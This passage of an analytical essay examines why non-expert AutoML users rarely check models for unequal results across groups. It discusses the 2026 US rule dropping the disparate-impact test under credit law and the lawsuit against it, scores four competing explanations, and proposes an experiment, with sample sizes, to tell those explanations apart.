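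American credit law has moved the other way. The consumer finance regulator's April 2026 rule states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies", as quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). Under an effects test, a lender can be liable for a policy that disproportionately harms one group, even if nobody intended the harm. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* says this is the first time in nearly 50 years that the agency has taken such a position, and that most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change.

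Lenders still may not discriminate on purpose, so the rule leaves them with a strong reason to delete the race column and a much weaker one to find out what the model does without it. An effects test would catch unintended gaps like those in the invented loan model.

Companies that test credit models for bias are among the plaintiffs challenging the rule, which suggests they expect lenders to buy fewer tests. The plaintiffs didn't ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect on July 21. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that briefing will run into January 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautions that courts may not agree with the agency's reading, which might be reason enough for a careful lender to keep testing.

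The law currently makes few AutoML users feel personally accountable for unequal results. The European duties could change that after 2027, but they fall on organisations, so they will reach the loan officer only if her bank passes them on. Even then, being accountable for "compliance" in general may help as little as being accountable for speed did in the flight experiment.

### Scoring the explanations

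The scores below are judgements of how well each explanation fits the evidence in the two situations an AutoML user may face. Evidence counts for more if a rival explanation would have predicted something different.

| Explanation | The tool runs no check unless asked | A preset check reports a misleading pass | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition error | Strong | Moderate | Some people who knew about the problem ignored it |
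| Weak incentives | Moderate | Moderate | Nobody has varied the stakes for AutoML users |
| Default effect | Moderate | Strong | Nobody has tested it on fairness settings |
| Complacency | Weak | Moderate | People working by hand didn't compare groups either |

Recognition error is most plausible as an explanation where the tool runs no check. Non-experts lack the relevant training by definition, and those in the mortgage experiment built much fairer models once a warning and a chart drew their attention to bias. The evidence from data scientists supports this explanation less clearly, because some could compare groups but didn't until reminded. That is a milder failure than not knowing that a choice exists, so a reminder might be enough for them, while a loan officer may need an explanation.

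An explanation based on weak incentives is consistent with what practitioners report about business pressure, and making students accountable for accuracy did reduce their errors in the flight simulation. But incentives can't be the whole explanation, because most of the engineers who received Cowgill's guide to correcting their data didn't follow it, even though they should have benefited from doing so.

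The data scientists who wrote their own code also somewhat weaken the case for the default effect as an explanation, because they didn't compare groups even though they had no preset fairness option to keep. The default effect is more convincing when a tool supplies a metric and a threshold, which closely resemble the preset savings rate that so many employees kept.

The results from the same data scientists are the main problem for the complacency explanation, because they suggest that there is little checking for an AutoML tool to reduce. Complacency is a better explanation when the tool reports that a model has passed a fairness check, since people in the flight and mammography experiments did worse with a misleading aid than others did without one. Even then, it is only a moderately good explanation, because a user who accepts the result may be following the vendor's advice or may not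 understand the metric. Existing experiments can't distinguish these possibilities from complacency.

Several causes can act on the same user in turn, so the scores aren't shares of the blame. Suppose that 40% of users know about the check, half of those think it worth running, and 80% of that half run it, with complacency stopping the rest. The share of users who run a check is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 16%. Eliminating complacency would raise that to 20%, giving everyone a good reason to check would raise it to 32%, and telling everyone about the check would raise it to 40%. A real cause that acts late in the sequence can therefore make little difference until someone addresses the earlier ones.

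### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers could test most of these explanations at once by extending the comparison of AutoML with guided manual work to include different default settings and a prompt for some participants. The participants would be loan officers or personnel staff without training in machine learning, and the invitation wouldn't mention fairness. For half of the people using each method, the software would run a fairness check automatically and put the results in a closed panel beside the accuracy score. The others would have to switch the check on in the settings before they could open the panel. Half of the participants in each of these four groups would get the prompt.

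The prompt should inform people without recommending that they look at results by group. It could explain that a model may be accurate overall and still make more mistakes about one group, and that the software can show these results.

As in the simpler comparison, each participant would build several models, and only a late one (here, the last) would have a serious gap. Participants would also handle routine messages as competing work. The main outcome would be whether they opened the panel for the last model. Researchers shouldn't pay participants for accuracy alone, because that would give them a reason to ignore everything else.

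The table shows invented results for four of the eight versions, assuming only one explanation is true at a time. Each figure is the share of participants who open the panel.

| Version | Complacency | Default effect | Recognition error | Weak incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML, check off, no prompt | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AutoML, check off, prompt | 10% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| AutoML, check on, no prompt | 10% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
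| By hand, check off, prompt | 30% | 10% | 30% | 10% |

Complacency and recognition error both predict 30% for people who work by hand after a prompt, but their predictions differ for AutoML users who get the same prompt. Recognition error also predicts a small rise when the check is on, because some people would learn from the panel's label that such a check exists.

If users accept the default settings because they have little incentive to check them, their behavior should not change in any version, since none of the three factors alters what participants stand to lose. But the same result could mean that the prompt was unclear or the panel was hard to find. Researchers who found no change could then pay some participants a bonus for reporting a serious gap between groups.

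Researchers would again need about 62 people in each group being compared for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 30%. Comparing the eight versions individually, as the table does, would therefore take 496 people. If the true rise were only to 20%, they would need about 200 people per version. These samples are large, but non-experts should be much easier to recruit than the data scientists in the Retrograde study.

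The researchers should also ask participants which group fared worst and record whether they changed the model, because someone can open the panel without understanding it. Participants who opened the panel, named the right group and kept the model anyway would have accepted the default after examining it.

A vendor could run part of the experiment on its own customers by varying the prompt and the default setting across new accounts. Those users would have realistic incentives because they would be building models for real employers. But the vendor couldn't easily assign some of them to work by hand, so the test of complacency would still need a laboratory.
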